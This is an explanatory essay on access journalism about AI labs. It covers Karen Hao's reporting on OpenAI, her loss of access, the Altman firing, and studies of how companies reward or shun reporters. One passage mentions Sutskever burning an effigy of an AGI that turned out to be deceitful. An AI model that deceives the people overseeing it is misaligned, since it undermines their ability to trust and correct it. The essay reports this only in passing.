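# Access journalism and AI labs: Karen Hao, OpenAI and reporters' dependence on insiders

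## Karen Hao's 2020 profile of OpenAI and how she lost access

In journalism, access means the interviews, office visits, early news and answers to questions that a company can grant or refuse a reporter. The reporter gets material that rivals lack, and the company gets attention and a chance to explain itself. Access journalism is reporting that relies on access from the people it covers. Critics use the term more narrowly, for reporting that a journalist has softened to keep that access. The concern matters for artificial intelligence (AI) labs because outsiders can check few of their statements about risks and precautions without help from an insider.

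OpenAI, the San Francisco lab that later released ChatGPT, was changing quickly in 2019. Its founders, among them Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had set it up as a nonprofit in late 2015 and promised to share its research. Its goal was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically valuable work. In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" arm, and in July it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, as Brown recounted in *OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk says secretive A.I. firm 'should be more open'*. The new arm capped investors' returns at 100 times their original stake, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary in the AI newsletter The Batch.

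### Three days in the office

Karen Hao was early in her career and covered AI for MIT Technology Review. She recalled in Cadwalladr's interview *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (2026) that her editor suggested a profile of OpenAI, and that she got the assignment because the lab did not yet seem important enough for the magazine's senior AI reporter. She emailed Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who had written about technology for Bloomberg Businessweek and The Register before joining the lab and later co-founded Anthropic, one of its main rivals. OpenAI offered Hao three days in its office, starting on 7 August 2019.

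Hao gives her fullest account of the visit in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI. When she arrived, Brockman, then chief technology officer, told her that the company had never given anyone so much access. But OpenAI kept some floors closed to her and moved a lunch outside. It also warned staff about her on Slack and gave her photograph to the security guard.

Hao acknowledges that most of this would be unremarkable at a technology company with unreleased research to protect. She told Cadwalladr that it struck her because OpenAI was a nonprofit that described itself as fully transparent. She also described her first meeting with Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Early on, she asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this problem rather than another, and Brockman paused for about 12 seconds. Hao had thought the question was easy, so she took the pause as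 a bad sign. She was recalling the meeting nearly seven years later, and a long pause can mean several things, but her reaction explains why she began to ask harder questions.

In addition to those three days of reporting, Hao conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the company and other experts in the field. Many of the current and former employees insisted on anonymity because they didn't have permission to speak or feared retaliation. She also obtained internal documents.

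### The profile of February 2020

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) appeared on 17 February 2020. It opened with the staff's annual vote on when AGI would arrive, in which half of them bet that it would come within 15 years. Hao found a "misalignment" between what OpenAI professed in public and how it operated in private, in a passage that Slashdot (2020) relayed under the same title. She wrote that competition and the pressure to raise money had, over time, eroded the lab's founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Employees' accounts suggested to her that the lab was "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image" and keeping its staff loyal.

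Hao's evidence on loyalty included OpenAI's charter, the 2018 document that sets out its mission. The company tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to it, and Brockman could recite it "like scripture", a detail The Next Web highlighted in *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). On secrecy, Hao described a research project that leadership considered a promising route to AGI and presented at a company meeting closed to interns. One of the internal documents dealt with the lab's standing among machine-learning researchers, whose respect it considered necessary for influencing government policy.

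GPT-2 raised questions about both secrecy and safety. OpenAI had announced the text-generating system in February 2019 and at first declined to release it, saying people could use it to produce disinformation. A lab that withholds a system for that reason is making a safety claim, a public statement about the risks of its AI or the precautions it takes, and the claim also advertises the system's power. In Hao's article, Britt Paris, a professor at Rutgers University, accused the company of trying to "capitalize off of panic". OpenAI had released the full system by the time the article came out. The profile did not establish whether the company's original fear was sincere, and Paris, as an outside critic, could only suspect its motives.

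Hao was milder about the lab's safety research. She interviewed Dario Amodei, the research director, whose strategy had some teams pursuing several approaches to more capable AI while others worked on making such systems safe by getting them to reflect human values, explain their decisions and learn without harming people. Amodei conceded that the safety work rested more on gut feeling than on established theory. Hao nevertheless portrayed him as sincere, and The Next Web noted that she stopped short of dismissing the company's humanitarian mission. She mainly criticised OpenAI's lack of candour, and did not report that it had released something dangerous or broken a specific safety commitment.

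OpenAI was under pressure to raise money partly because of a technical bet. Researchers disagreed over whether AGI needed new ideas or only more computing power applied to existing ones, and Hao placed OpenAI almost entirely in the second camp. She wrote that most of its breakthroughs came from applying far more computation to techniques that other labs had invented. Computation is expensive, and OpenAI (2024) gave much the same explanation in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post responding to a lawsuit by Musk. It wrote that AGI would take far more resources than the founders had imagined, and that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Microsoft's single investment was several times as large. Hao and OpenAI broadly agree on why the structure changed, but they differ over whether OpenAI was honest with the public about what the change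 did to its character.

The donation figures also show how a lab's announcements can come to be reported as fact. In 2015 OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding commitments, by its own account at Musk's urging. Brown, writing in the week of the profile, reported that Musk had donated $1 billion. The 2024 figures come from a party to a lawsuit, so they deserve some caution, but an accounting dispute could not explain the gap between $1 billion and $45 million.

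### Musk and readers worried about AI risk

Musk responded on Twitter the same day. He wrote that OpenAI "should be more open" and that governments should regulate every organisation that develops advanced AI, including his own company Tesla. He also replied to a months-old post that asked whether the nonprofit was using early goodwill to slide toward profit, and called its concerns reasonable. He wrote of Amodei, "Confidence in Dario for safety is not high." Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* noted that he wrote this even though Hao's report was somewhat positive.

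The remark is weak evidence about safety at OpenAI. Musk had left the board in 2018, citing possible conflicts with Tesla's own AI work, and Fortune's *Elon Musk history with ChatGPT maker OpenAI* (2022) quotes his 2020 admission that he had "only very limited insight" into the lab. But the remark did shape the coverage. Brown, The Irish Times in *Elon Musk calls for more regulation in advanced AI research* and Holmes in *Elon Musk just criticized the artificial intelligence company he helped found* all led with Musk, so many readers will have encountered Hao's findings as background to a dispute between Musk and his former project. Holmes asked OpenAI for comment and received no immediate response.

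In an online discussion of the profile, several people who worried about the dangers of advanced AI called it unfair. One participant endorsed the verdict of Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and a past critic of OpenAI, that the piece had the tone of a hit piece without an actual hit. Another concluded that no one should trust Hao in future. One reader agreed that the tone was harsher than the content justified but defended two of the profile's criticisms, saying that the name OpenAI leads people to expect openness and that the lab's announcements did sound like hype. The example was OpenAI's statement that the computing platform it was building with Microsoft "will scale to AGI", with no "we hope" attached.

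One reader in that discussion argued that people should say publicly when a journalist has been uncharitable, partly to warn others and partly to change journalists' incentives, since a reporter who writes such pieces should expect fewer invitations and less information. Critics of access journalism describe the same mechanism as a threat to honest reporting. The reader considered it a reasonable way to encourage fairness, and it is one from the point of view of someone who believes a profile was unfair. The difficulty is that a story's subjects are usually the ones who decide whether it was unfair.

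Commenters in a Tildes thread on *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* disagreed about how much Hao had revealed. One found little new in the article and called it a recap of recent history. Another had long suspected that the GPT-2 decision was partly a publicity stunt, and after reading the article thought this might be right.

### Altman's email and the three-year silence

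Altman, by then chief executive, wrote to the staff about the profile, and Hao prints parts of his email in *Empire of AI*. He thought the article was bad for the company but not catastrophic. He granted that some of the criticism was fair, including the point about a gap between how people perceived OpenAI and what it was. He proposed better messaging as the remedy, but defended the new corporate structure and tighter confidentiality as adaptations that served the mission. He considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue, and the company had begun to investigate it.

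The email can be read as an admission that OpenAI preferred managing its image to changing its conduct. It can also be read more charitably, because if Altman believed that the restructuring was right and that the public had an outdated picture of the lab, explaining the new arrangement better was a sensible response to the criticism. On either reading, the email shows that Altman privately accepted part of the profile's central finding, which makes it harder to defend the complaint that Hao had made no valid criticism.

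Hao then reports that OpenAI did not speak to her for three years. She said the same in 2025 in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, where she called the company "deeply unhappy" with the profile.

Hao told the story somewhat differently when she spoke to Cadwalladr before a London audience in May 2026. She said that OpenAI had "blacklisted" her from ever interviewing its people again. She summarised Altman's email as a warning that the article would hurt fundraising, followed by an appeal to keep working, prove the reporter wrong and avoid a public fight that would draw more attention to her. She did not mention the leak or his concession that some of the criticism was fair. The printed version is the better guide because Hao quotes from the email there, whereas on stage she was summarising it from memory. The difference affects the argument, since in the spoken version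 OpenAI shuts out a reporter over bad publicity, while in the printed one its chief executive is most troubled by a breach of confidentiality.

### Explaining the silence

The account of the silence comes from Hao herself. It is specific, she has repeated it consistently apart from the looser wording of 2026, and it fits the wish to avoid a public fight. But there is little evidence from OpenAI's side. The company gave Holmes no immediate answer in the week of publication, and in its 2024 post it was replying to Musk, not to Hao. A record of her unanswered requests, or confirmation from someone who handled the company's press relations at the time, would better support her account.

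Even if Hao's account of the silence is accurate, the reason for it is uncertain. OpenAI may have stopped talking to her because she criticised it, because she had obtained its documents, or because it was growing more guarded with everyone. Altman's ranking of his grievances suggests that the leak was the reason. So does the Tildes reader's impression that the article held few surprises, since OpenAI would have had little reason to shun her for three years over facts that were already known. But the email doesn't establish why the company stopped talking to her, and its leaders could have resented both the leak and the criticism. Separating these causes would require checking whether OpenAI kept talking to a reporter who criticised it just as sharply without leaked material, and to another who published leaks in a friendly story.

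The distinction may matter less to a reporter than to someone explaining the company's motives. Leaked documents are a basic tool of accountability reporting, which tests what powerful people say against evidence they do not control. A lab that cuts off reporters who use such documents makes that work harder, even if it does not object to criticism itself.

The case is also weaker evidence for the other half of the critics' argument, that reporters go easy on companies for fear of losing access. Hao did not go easy, or at least not enough to satisfy OpenAI. She told Cadwalladr that she had been "quite nice" to the company and had not understood the game of access journalism, so fear of a penalty is very unlikely to have restrained her. Her account describes what a lab may do after publication and provides little evidence of what other reporters leave out beforehand. Stories like hers are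 also more likely to come to light, because a journalist who loses access has a reason to talk about it, while one who publishes a tough article and still gets the next interview does not.

The profile combined access journalism with reporting from unofficial sources. OpenAI's invitation let Hao interview Brockman, Sutskever and Amodei, and the floors closed to her during the visit first made her suspicious. She could check what the executives told her against documents and the accounts of anonymous employees. Much of what she learned about fear of retaliation came from these unofficial sources, but she could show Amodei conceding how improvised the safety work was only because she had interviewed him. After February 2020 she no longer had official access. She told Cadwalladr that she wondered at the time whether she had misunderstood her job, until her mentors advised her that when a company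 closes one door another is always open, and that she had to find it.

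## Empire of AI, a book written without OpenAI's cooperation

Hao published *Empire of AI* in May 2025 without official access to OpenAI. The book draws on "over 300 interviews with around 260 people" and a large body of correspondence and documents, according to a passage quoted in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*. More than 90 of those people, about a third, were current or former OpenAI employees, some of them executives, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarised an extract in The Atlantic. Big Think was wrong to write that all 260 worked at the company or were close to it, because Hao also interviewed water activists in Chile and data workers in Kenya.

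Hao described how she works in *'Every Reporter has an AI Story to Tell'*, an interview with the Global Investigative Journalism Network. She relies heavily on LinkedIn and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. For each investigation she keeps a spreadsheet of everyone she might talk to, with whether they have replied, her notes and the terms on which they agreed to speak. She wishes she had known early in her career how to write a proper "no surprises" email, in which a reporter tells the subjects of a story, before publication, what it will include about them. This gives even a company that refuses interviews a chance to point out mistakes.

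### The argument, and what it says about safety

*Empire of AI* argues that the AI industry has become a modern form of empire. Ever-larger models need enormous amounts of data, energy, water and cheap labour, much of it from poorer countries, and Hao compares how companies obtain these to colonial extraction. She also says the companies control what outsiders can know about the technology and justify their expansion by promising that AGI will benefit everyone. Altman's personality matters less to this argument than the position he holds. Hao told Cadwalladr that replacing a bad leader with a good one would not solve the problem, because a few people would still make decisions for billions who have no formal way to hold them accountable.

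Hao's most interesting finding about safety is that some people at AI companies sincerely believe their talk of catastrophe. She started out thinking much as many of the industry's critics do, that such talk is a form of marketing. But she met employees whose voices shook when they told her that AGI could destroy humanity, and others who expected it to make the world perfect. She recounts that Sutskever burned a wooden effigy at a company retreat. It represented an AGI that OpenAI had thought was good and then discovered to be deceitful.

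Hao had no reason to flatter OpenAI and had expected to find something else, so her testimony on this point is fairly strong. It does not show that the fears are correct. A sincere belief can also be useful to a company, and according to Big Think, Hao thinks OpenAI's mission has worked as marketing even if the fear behind it was real.

Transformer's *Book Review*, which covered Hao's book together with a rival one, called her reporting exemplary but objected that she dismisses catastrophic risks as speculative and a distraction. If that criticism is fair, *Empire of AI* is a better guide to whether OpenAI's leaders were honest about safety than to how dangerous their technology might be.

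### The failed talks over cooperation

OpenAI at first agreed to take part in the book, Hao said in a Mashable interview reposted by Creative Collaboration as *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025). She told the company that she would bring a critical perspective but wanted to give it every opportunity to challenge her criticisms, and she credits it with being open to that. By her account, the two sides negotiated for almost six months before OpenAI suddenly changed its mind. The talks qualify her later remark that the company had blacklisted her, since for a time it was discussing interviews with her.

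While she was negotiating with the communications team, Hao hesitated to approach people inside the company. As the talks dragged on, she began to wonder whether OpenAI was offering interviews as "a carrot" to limit how many people she contacted herself. When she ran short of time, she started emailing employees directly. She suspects that this annoyed the company, which had other authors to work with and decided it didn't need her.

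Hao presents both her suspicion about the carrot and her explanation for the reversal as guesses. A press office that was disorganised or divided over the book would have caused the same delay. Her emails with the communications team might show which it was. Whatever OpenAI intended, the prospect of access restrained her for a while, even though she never received any. A reporter in that position can protect herself by setting a deadline, or by saying at the start that she'll contact employees in the meantime.

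Shortly before publication, Altman posted on X that several books about him and OpenAI were coming out and that the company had taken part in only two, by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal and Ashlee Vance, a biographer of Musk. He wrote that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but that these two authors were trying to. He didn't mention Hao, although Mashable took her to be his target. Altman thus confirmed that OpenAI had cooperated with some authors and not others, but he didn't explain why it had turned Hao down. The post also brought Hao publicity, since journalists told her they now had to see what was in the book.

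### Two accounts of Altman's firing

Vance's book was still forthcoming in May 2025 and does not appear to have been published since. Hagey's *The Optimist* came out on the same day as *Empire of AI* and draws on more than 200 interviews, according to its publisher, W. W. Norton. The Economist, reviewing both books in *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, noted that Hagey had access to Altman, his family and friends, and many of the other main characters. It called her book "the authorised version" but said it was no hagiography.

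Both books cover the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and then took him back after the staff revolted. If dependence on access had softened Hagey's book, one would expect it to show in her account of that week.

In Hao's account, the push to remove Altman came from Sutskever and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and not from the outside board members, as people had commonly assumed. Murati complained of a toxic management style. Sutskever sent the board member Helen Toner self-destructing documents about what he considered Altman's lies, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of an extract from the book.

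Hagey also reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of the extract, Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman had also failed to tell the board about a test Microsoft ran in India.

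Hao's version is similar. In the Atlantic extract, as Slashdot summarised it, Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" not long before his removal. The board had already found that he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, the committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft. The breach was probably the Indian test. Hao also reports that Sutskever told three board members he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". Transformer found that she corroborated virtually everything in Hagey's book and often added to it.

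Hagey and Hao differ more in how they judge the facts. Hagey, in The Economist's reading, attributes some of Altman's behaviour to a dislike of conflict and a habit of moving fast, while Hao accuses OpenAI of betraying its mission. Transformer thought Hagey was sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, especially about the agreements OpenAI had used to discourage departing employees from criticising it. Hao treats that episode as another case of Altman lying. The Economist thought Hao went too far in likening AI labs to colonial empires.

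Access may have caused some of this difference. The Economist says that being kept at arm's length gave Hao's account "more bite", and Hao says the refusal made her report more aggressively, although it also made OpenAI's perspective harder to represent accurately. But she had developed the empire argument from articles on "AI colonialism" that she wrote in 2020 and 2021, and before OpenAI turned her down, she had told the company to expect criticism. OpenAI also chose which authors to help. If it chose those it expected to be more sympathetic, the books would have differed in tone even if access had no influence. Two books are too few to separate this selection effect from the influence of access.

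Hagey's access did not satisfy every reader, either. In *On Sam Altman*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), who writes about AI risk, was disappointed not to find a window into Altman's inner world. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker in 2026, praised both authors' work in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, but added that the public still had no definitive understanding of the evidence behind the accusations that Altman was dishonest. Official interviews and a large network of unofficial sources had not fully provided that understanding.

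### The water figure

The best-known error in *Empire of AI* concerns a data centre that Google proposed to build in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile. Hao originally wrote that it could need "more than one thousand times" the water consumed by the entire local population (quoted in WIRED, 2025), but the true ratio was about one to one.

Andy Masley runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Masley had spent months questioning claims about AI and water when he noticed the figure while reading parts of the book. Masley (2025) estimated that the centre would use about 22% as much water as the city. Hao replied to him in November 2025, and the material she sent seemed to him to confirm his suspicion.

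Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that labelled cubic metres of residential water use as litres. One cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the population's consumption looked 1,000 times too small. According to Google's environmental report, the centre could use 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. The roughly 88,000 residents of Cerrillos used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019. The centre's possible use is 1.045 times that amount, so the corrected sentence says it could use more water than the whole population.

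Hao accepted that a sense check would have caught the error. The wrong units implied that each resident of Cerrillos used about 160 millilitres of water a day, less than a glass, for drinking, cooking, washing and everything else.

Her new figure is still nearly five times Masley's. She uses the maximum that Google would have had permission to draw, arguing that nobody agrees on how far to discount it and that companies sometimes ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain. "Could use" fairly describes a maximum, but the comparison sets the most the data centre might take against what households actually took, so it isn't a forecast. Hao also corrected her statement that AI demand could "consume" a vast quantity of fresh water worldwide by 2027. She changed "consume" to "use" because much of the water that data centres and power stations withdraw goes back to its source.

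OpenAI's cooperation would almost certainly not have prevented the Chilean error, because OpenAI had no part in the project and the faulty number came from a government. An independent fact-checker might have caught it, as might Google if Hao had sent the company the exact comparison before publication. The lack of cooperation matters more for passages about OpenAI itself, where its staff could have corrected dates, technical details or the sequence of events.

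### The trial as a check on Hao's account

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in California in the spring of 2026 and provided evidence that did not depend on the company's goodwill or on Hao's sources. Hao believed the evidence supported her reporting, and said in an interview a few days after the trial that she was glad so many of her findings had come out in court. The interview reappeared as Prophecy Update's *I Saw Up Close The Dark Reality Of OpenAI’s Race* (2026).

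The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, after three weeks of testimony, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The verdict cannot vindicate Hao because the jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. The trial exhibits are more useful for checking her account.

Hao's main claim since 2020 has been that OpenAI's public account of itself did not match what its leaders were doing in private. Some of Brockman's personal notes support this. In November 2017, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Afterwards, according to Fortune (2026), Brockman wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit company without him. Because Brockman was writing privately and against his own interest, this is better evidence than a former colleague's recollection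 years later. However, it concerns candour toward one co-founder rather than toward the public, which is the subject of Hao's claim.

She also says that the founders wanted both to protect humanity and to beat and dominate their competitors. The notes support this claim less well. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He was clearly thinking about his own wealth, but one private question does not establish what drove the company's decisions. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) went further and concluded that the trial had revealed an industry consumed by power struggles and profit motives. But Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to pick the most embarrassing lines, and Altman accused Musk of suing to help his own AI company.

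### Depending on insiders instead of the press office

After OpenAI refused to cooperate, Hao no longer had to please its communications team, but she still needed current and former employees to trust her enough to explain what happened inside the company. Those sources have interests too. They may be angry about how a manager treated them or anxious to justify their own part in events. Some become competitors, like the safety researchers who fell out with Altman and founded Anthropic, or Sutskever and Murati, who have both since started AI companies. Such competitors may be telling the truth about OpenAI, but they also stand to gain if its reputation suffers.

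Altman's firing shows how hard insiders can be to read. Murati gave the board some of its most detailed evidence against him, and the board felt unable to reveal this. She then led her colleagues in a revolt against the board, according to a passage from Hagey's book quoted by Manton (2025). A reporter who knew only her public conduct that week would have taken her for one of Altman's firmest supporters, and few who had heard only her complaints to the board would have expected her to lead the revolt.

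The agreement between Hao and Hagey is also weaker evidence than it looks. The legal scholar Tim Wu, who reviewed both books for The New York Times, observed that they rely on similar sources, according to the *Empire of AI* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. If the same few people described the same board meeting to both authors, the second book adds little confirmation. A reporter can guard against this by asking each source whether they saw an event or heard about it, and from whom. Five employees who all heard a story from Murati count as one source. Messages and memos written at the time are better evidence than memories, and an account is more convincing when it also comes from someone who would prefer it to be false.

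Reporters can become as protective of unofficial sources as of a press office. Transformer complained that Hao passed on the views of prominent AI ethics critics without questioning them, and those critics largely share her outlook. Reporters can guard against this by questioning friendly sources as hard as hostile ones, and by telling readers what a source stands to gain unless that would expose the source. Anonymity limits what a reporter can disclose, so readers often have to trust that she has made these checks.

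## Surveys and statistical studies of reporters who depend on companies

Hao's falling-out with OpenAI is a single case. Research on business journalists gives a better idea of how common her experience is, because they too write about companies that can refuse to talk to them.

### What financial journalists expect after a critical story

Call, Emett and colleagues (2022) surveyed 462 financial journalists and interviewed 18 for *Meet the press*. According to *How Financial Journalists Work*, LeCompte's summary of an early draft, they emailed 14 questions to 4,590 journalists in April 2018, so about one in ten replied. More than 70% of the respondents worked at eight large organisations, including The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg News and Reuters (Roush, 2018, *Biz journalists want to write exclusive stories, not just disseminate*).

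These journalists depended heavily on the companies they covered. When writing about a firm, 63% said they were very likely to use private contacts with its management, and 75% said they were very likely to deal with its media relations staff. Only 49% were very likely to use the annual and quarterly reports that American listed companies must file with regulators. The journalists had a reason to seek private contact, since 79% said exclusive content was very important in how their employers judged their work.

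After a negative article, 53% of the business reporters surveyed thought it very likely that the company's media relations officer would contact them, and 22% thought it very likely that they would lose access to management. A call from a press officer is much milder than losing access, and may only point out a mistake. OpenAI's silence towards Hao is the kind of reaction that those 22% of reporters expected.

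The 22% figure is the share of respondents who considered losing access very likely, and some of the other 78% may have thought it fairly likely. The figure doesn't measure how many had lost access or how often companies retaliate. Both Roush and the published abstract use the word "often" for the penalties reporters face, which fits the calls from press officers better than the loss of access.

The survey is also better evidence that reporters have an incentive to please companies than that they act on it. The draft's abstract, which PJ Media (2018) quoted, described incentives for "putting a positive spin on company news to maintain access" as "substantial". But 83% of the respondents said that holding firms accountable was a very important motive, and 94% said accuracy was very important in how their employers judged them. Reporters can resist the pressure they feel, though few would tell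 a researcher that they had given in. LeCompte warns that especially scrupulous journalists may have been more likely to answer. Reporters with a grievance against a company may also have been more likely to answer, which would push the results the other way.

### Executives who flatter, shun and vouch

In *Avoiding Bad Press*, Westphal and Deephouse (2011) used a large survey of relations between chief executives and journalists to study how executives' behaviour affects later coverage. They tested whether journalists report more positively on a firm when its chief executive ingratiates himself or herself with them after the firm discloses low earnings. They also tested whether journalists become less likely to criticise a firm when they notice that its chief executive has limited or cut off contact with another journalist for writing something negative.

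The data supported both. The finding about other journalists matters most for the argument about access, because it means a company can influence many reporters by punishing one. It would also make Hao's case more important than it looks, because even if the silence did not soften her own work, her colleagues could have learned from it what to expect.

Shani and Westphal (2016), in *Persona Non Grata?*, extended the idea to executives whom the journalist had not criticised. They found that a reporter who wrote negatively about one company's leaders tended to get a colder reception from leaders of other companies, especially those who were friends with the criticised executive, were demographically similar or identified strongly with the corporate elite. This distancing had "a powerful influence" on how positive or negative the journalist's later coverage was across all the firms they covered,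 and its strength varied with the journalist's career stage.

Westphal, Park and colleagues (2012), in *Helping Other CEOs Avoid Bad Press*, studied chief executives who put in a good word for one another with reporters. They surveyed executives and journalists and combined the answers with data on large and mid-sized listed American companies from 1999 to 2007. In one of their preliminary interviews, the head of a food-processing company recalled that a retail executive had told a reporter that industry conditions were to blame for the food company's weak earnings. When the retailer had a bad quarter about a year later, the food executive returned the favour.

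Such favours complicate the evidence on flattery, because after a bad quarter a company's own people and its allies elsewhere may all be talking to the same reporter. Westphal and colleagues found that this outside support may account for some of the apparent effect of a company's attempts to manage its image. A reporter may also reasonably find the outside executive convincing, since someone in the same industry knows the business and seems to have less to gain.

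The abstracts of the 2011 and 2016 papers give the direction or importance of these effects but not their size, and a statistically significant effect can still be too small for a reader to notice. All three papers are on the publication list of Westphal, a management professor at the University of Michigan, so they count as one line of research, and a replication by a separate team would add a good deal of evidence.

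### When closeness stops helping

Reporters want access mainly because talking to insiders can improve their reporting. *The Hidden Face of the Media* (Li, 2015), a doctoral dissertation, tested for this improvement in 132,107 Wall Street Journal articles about roughly 1,500 listed American companies. The articles, by 1,404 journalists, appeared between July 1995 and June 2012.

Li compared the words in each article with those in the ten previous articles about the same company. An article scored 0 if it used the same words as the earlier ones and 1 if it shared none. Li then checked whether higher-scoring articles came before larger earnings surprises, meaning quarterly results that differed more from analysts' forecasts or from the company's past pattern. If they did, the articles probably contained information that the forecasts had missed.

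Articles by experienced reporters and by columnists were more informative in this sense, and more so when they quoted company insiders. Li excluded quotes from public material such as annual reports and conference calls, so the remaining quotes are a reasonable measure of access. The benefit of quoting insiders was small. For columnists, it strengthened the link between new wording and the size of the surprise by 0.013. Even for an article with entirely new wording, that is roughly a hundredth of a standard deviation in earnings.

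Even this advantage disappeared when experienced reporters were close to a company. Li considered a reporter less independent after at least two years and more than ten articles on the same firm. A separate measure identified reporters who had written more than ten articles about a firm and got over half of their first-hand information from its management. Neither group's articles helped predict earnings. In one test of the first group, the remaining link was 0.006 (p = 0.686), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

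Li concludes that reporters need both access and independence. That is plausible, but reporters who cover the same company for years also have to write up its routine announcements, which may contain little information about future earnings however independent the reporter is. Li's main measure also tracks how informative an article is, not how gently it treats the company, so a flattering article and a hostile one could receive the same score.

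### The selection effect

Companies choose which reporters to talk to, so larger studies of access face the same selection effect as the comparison of Hao's and Hagey's books. In an invented example, 20 reporters cover an AI lab, and their articles are scored for softness from 0 to 10. The five friendliest reporters score 8 and the other 15 score 4. If the lab invites only those five to its office, the articles by reporters with access will be four points softer on average than everyone else's, even though access has not changed how anyone writes.

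The selection effect can still matter to readers, since the lab's friendliest reporters get its news first. But it is a different problem from influence, where access changes what reporters write. An editor could limit influence by moving reporters off the beat before they grow too close to the lab, and could limit selection by refusing to let the lab choose who gets the interview.

Comparing each reporter's work before and after the invitation helps to separate the two. If the five invented reporters had scored 8 before the visit and 9 afterwards, the gap would be five points, of which at most one would be due to access. This comparison can still mislead. For example, one of the other reporters, who normally scores 4, might publish an unusually harsh article that scores 1, lose access to the lab, and then score 4 on the next article. The reporter may have returned to normal regardless of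 the punishment. To check, a researcher would need to compare that reporter with others who wrote something just as harsh and kept their access. Having the lab choose its visitors by lottery would be a better test, but the lab would have little reason to do so.

The survey by Call and colleagues cannot separate selection from influence because it did not measure how articles changed. Li's study can't either, since reporters and their editors decided who covered which company and whom to call. The studies by Westphal and Deephouse and by Shani and Westphal come closest because they relate executives' actions to what journalists wrote afterwards. If companies only sorted reporters into friends and critics, a reporter whom executives shunned would keep writing as before. Selection also wouldn't explain why punishing one journalist deters others. Still, neither study assigned access at random,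 and coverage can become kinder for other reasons, such as a recovery in the company's business. The two studies make influence more likely than not among the companies they covered, but they don't prove it.

### Who gets quoted in news about AI

Research on AI coverage mostly counts topics and sources. In 2018, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed eight months of articles in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A later Reuters Institute review, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, notes that 33% of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and mentions similar findings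 from Canada. These studies describe coverage from well before ChatGPT.

In a more recent study, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found a larger share for industry. Of the people quoted in the New York Times articles she examined from January to March 2024, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned were from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper tended to call industry employees "experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

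The study covered one newspaper over three months, and its result depends on which articles were chosen. One of Barakat's examples is a report on a lawsuit that X, Musk's social network, brought against a group that studies online hate. If many of the articles were about technology companies' business or legal affairs, they would likely quote many people from technology companies.

Newer studies are larger but are mostly about other questions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) analysed 293,729 mainstream articles about generative AI from January 2022 to July 2025 and found that they concentrated on technological and corporate developments, regulation and ethical concerns. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared how outlets in different countries covered the risks of AI, using 12,385 articles about negative impacts. *Framing Generative AI* (2026)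 is closer to the subject because it analyses whom elite American media quote, as well as whom they hold responsible for ethical problems.

None of these studies measures access itself. An executive's words may come from an exclusive interview, a press release, a social media post or a court document, and a simple count of sources doesn't distinguish between them. A high count of industry sources also doesn't mean that an article is gentle. Hao's critical 2020 profile of OpenAI would probably look very dependent on industry by this measure, since many of the people she interviewed were current or former employees.

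Researchers could build on Li's method by separating quotes that reporters obtained first-hand from those available to everyone, and then checking whether the same reporter treats a lab's safety claims differently after gaining or losing interviews. They would need the reporters' help, because reporters' private sources are not always identifiable from their articles.

### From listed companies to AI labs

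The business studies mostly concern publicly traded companies. These companies have to publish regular financial accounts, and analysts follow many of them, so a reporter who loses an interview can still check much of what management says. When OpenAI stopped talking to Hao, it was a nonprofit with a capped-profit arm and published far less. Reporters covering such a lab may depend more on insiders than the journalists in these studies did. Google and Microsoft are publicly traded, but their accounts are little help in checking whether a model passed its safety tests.

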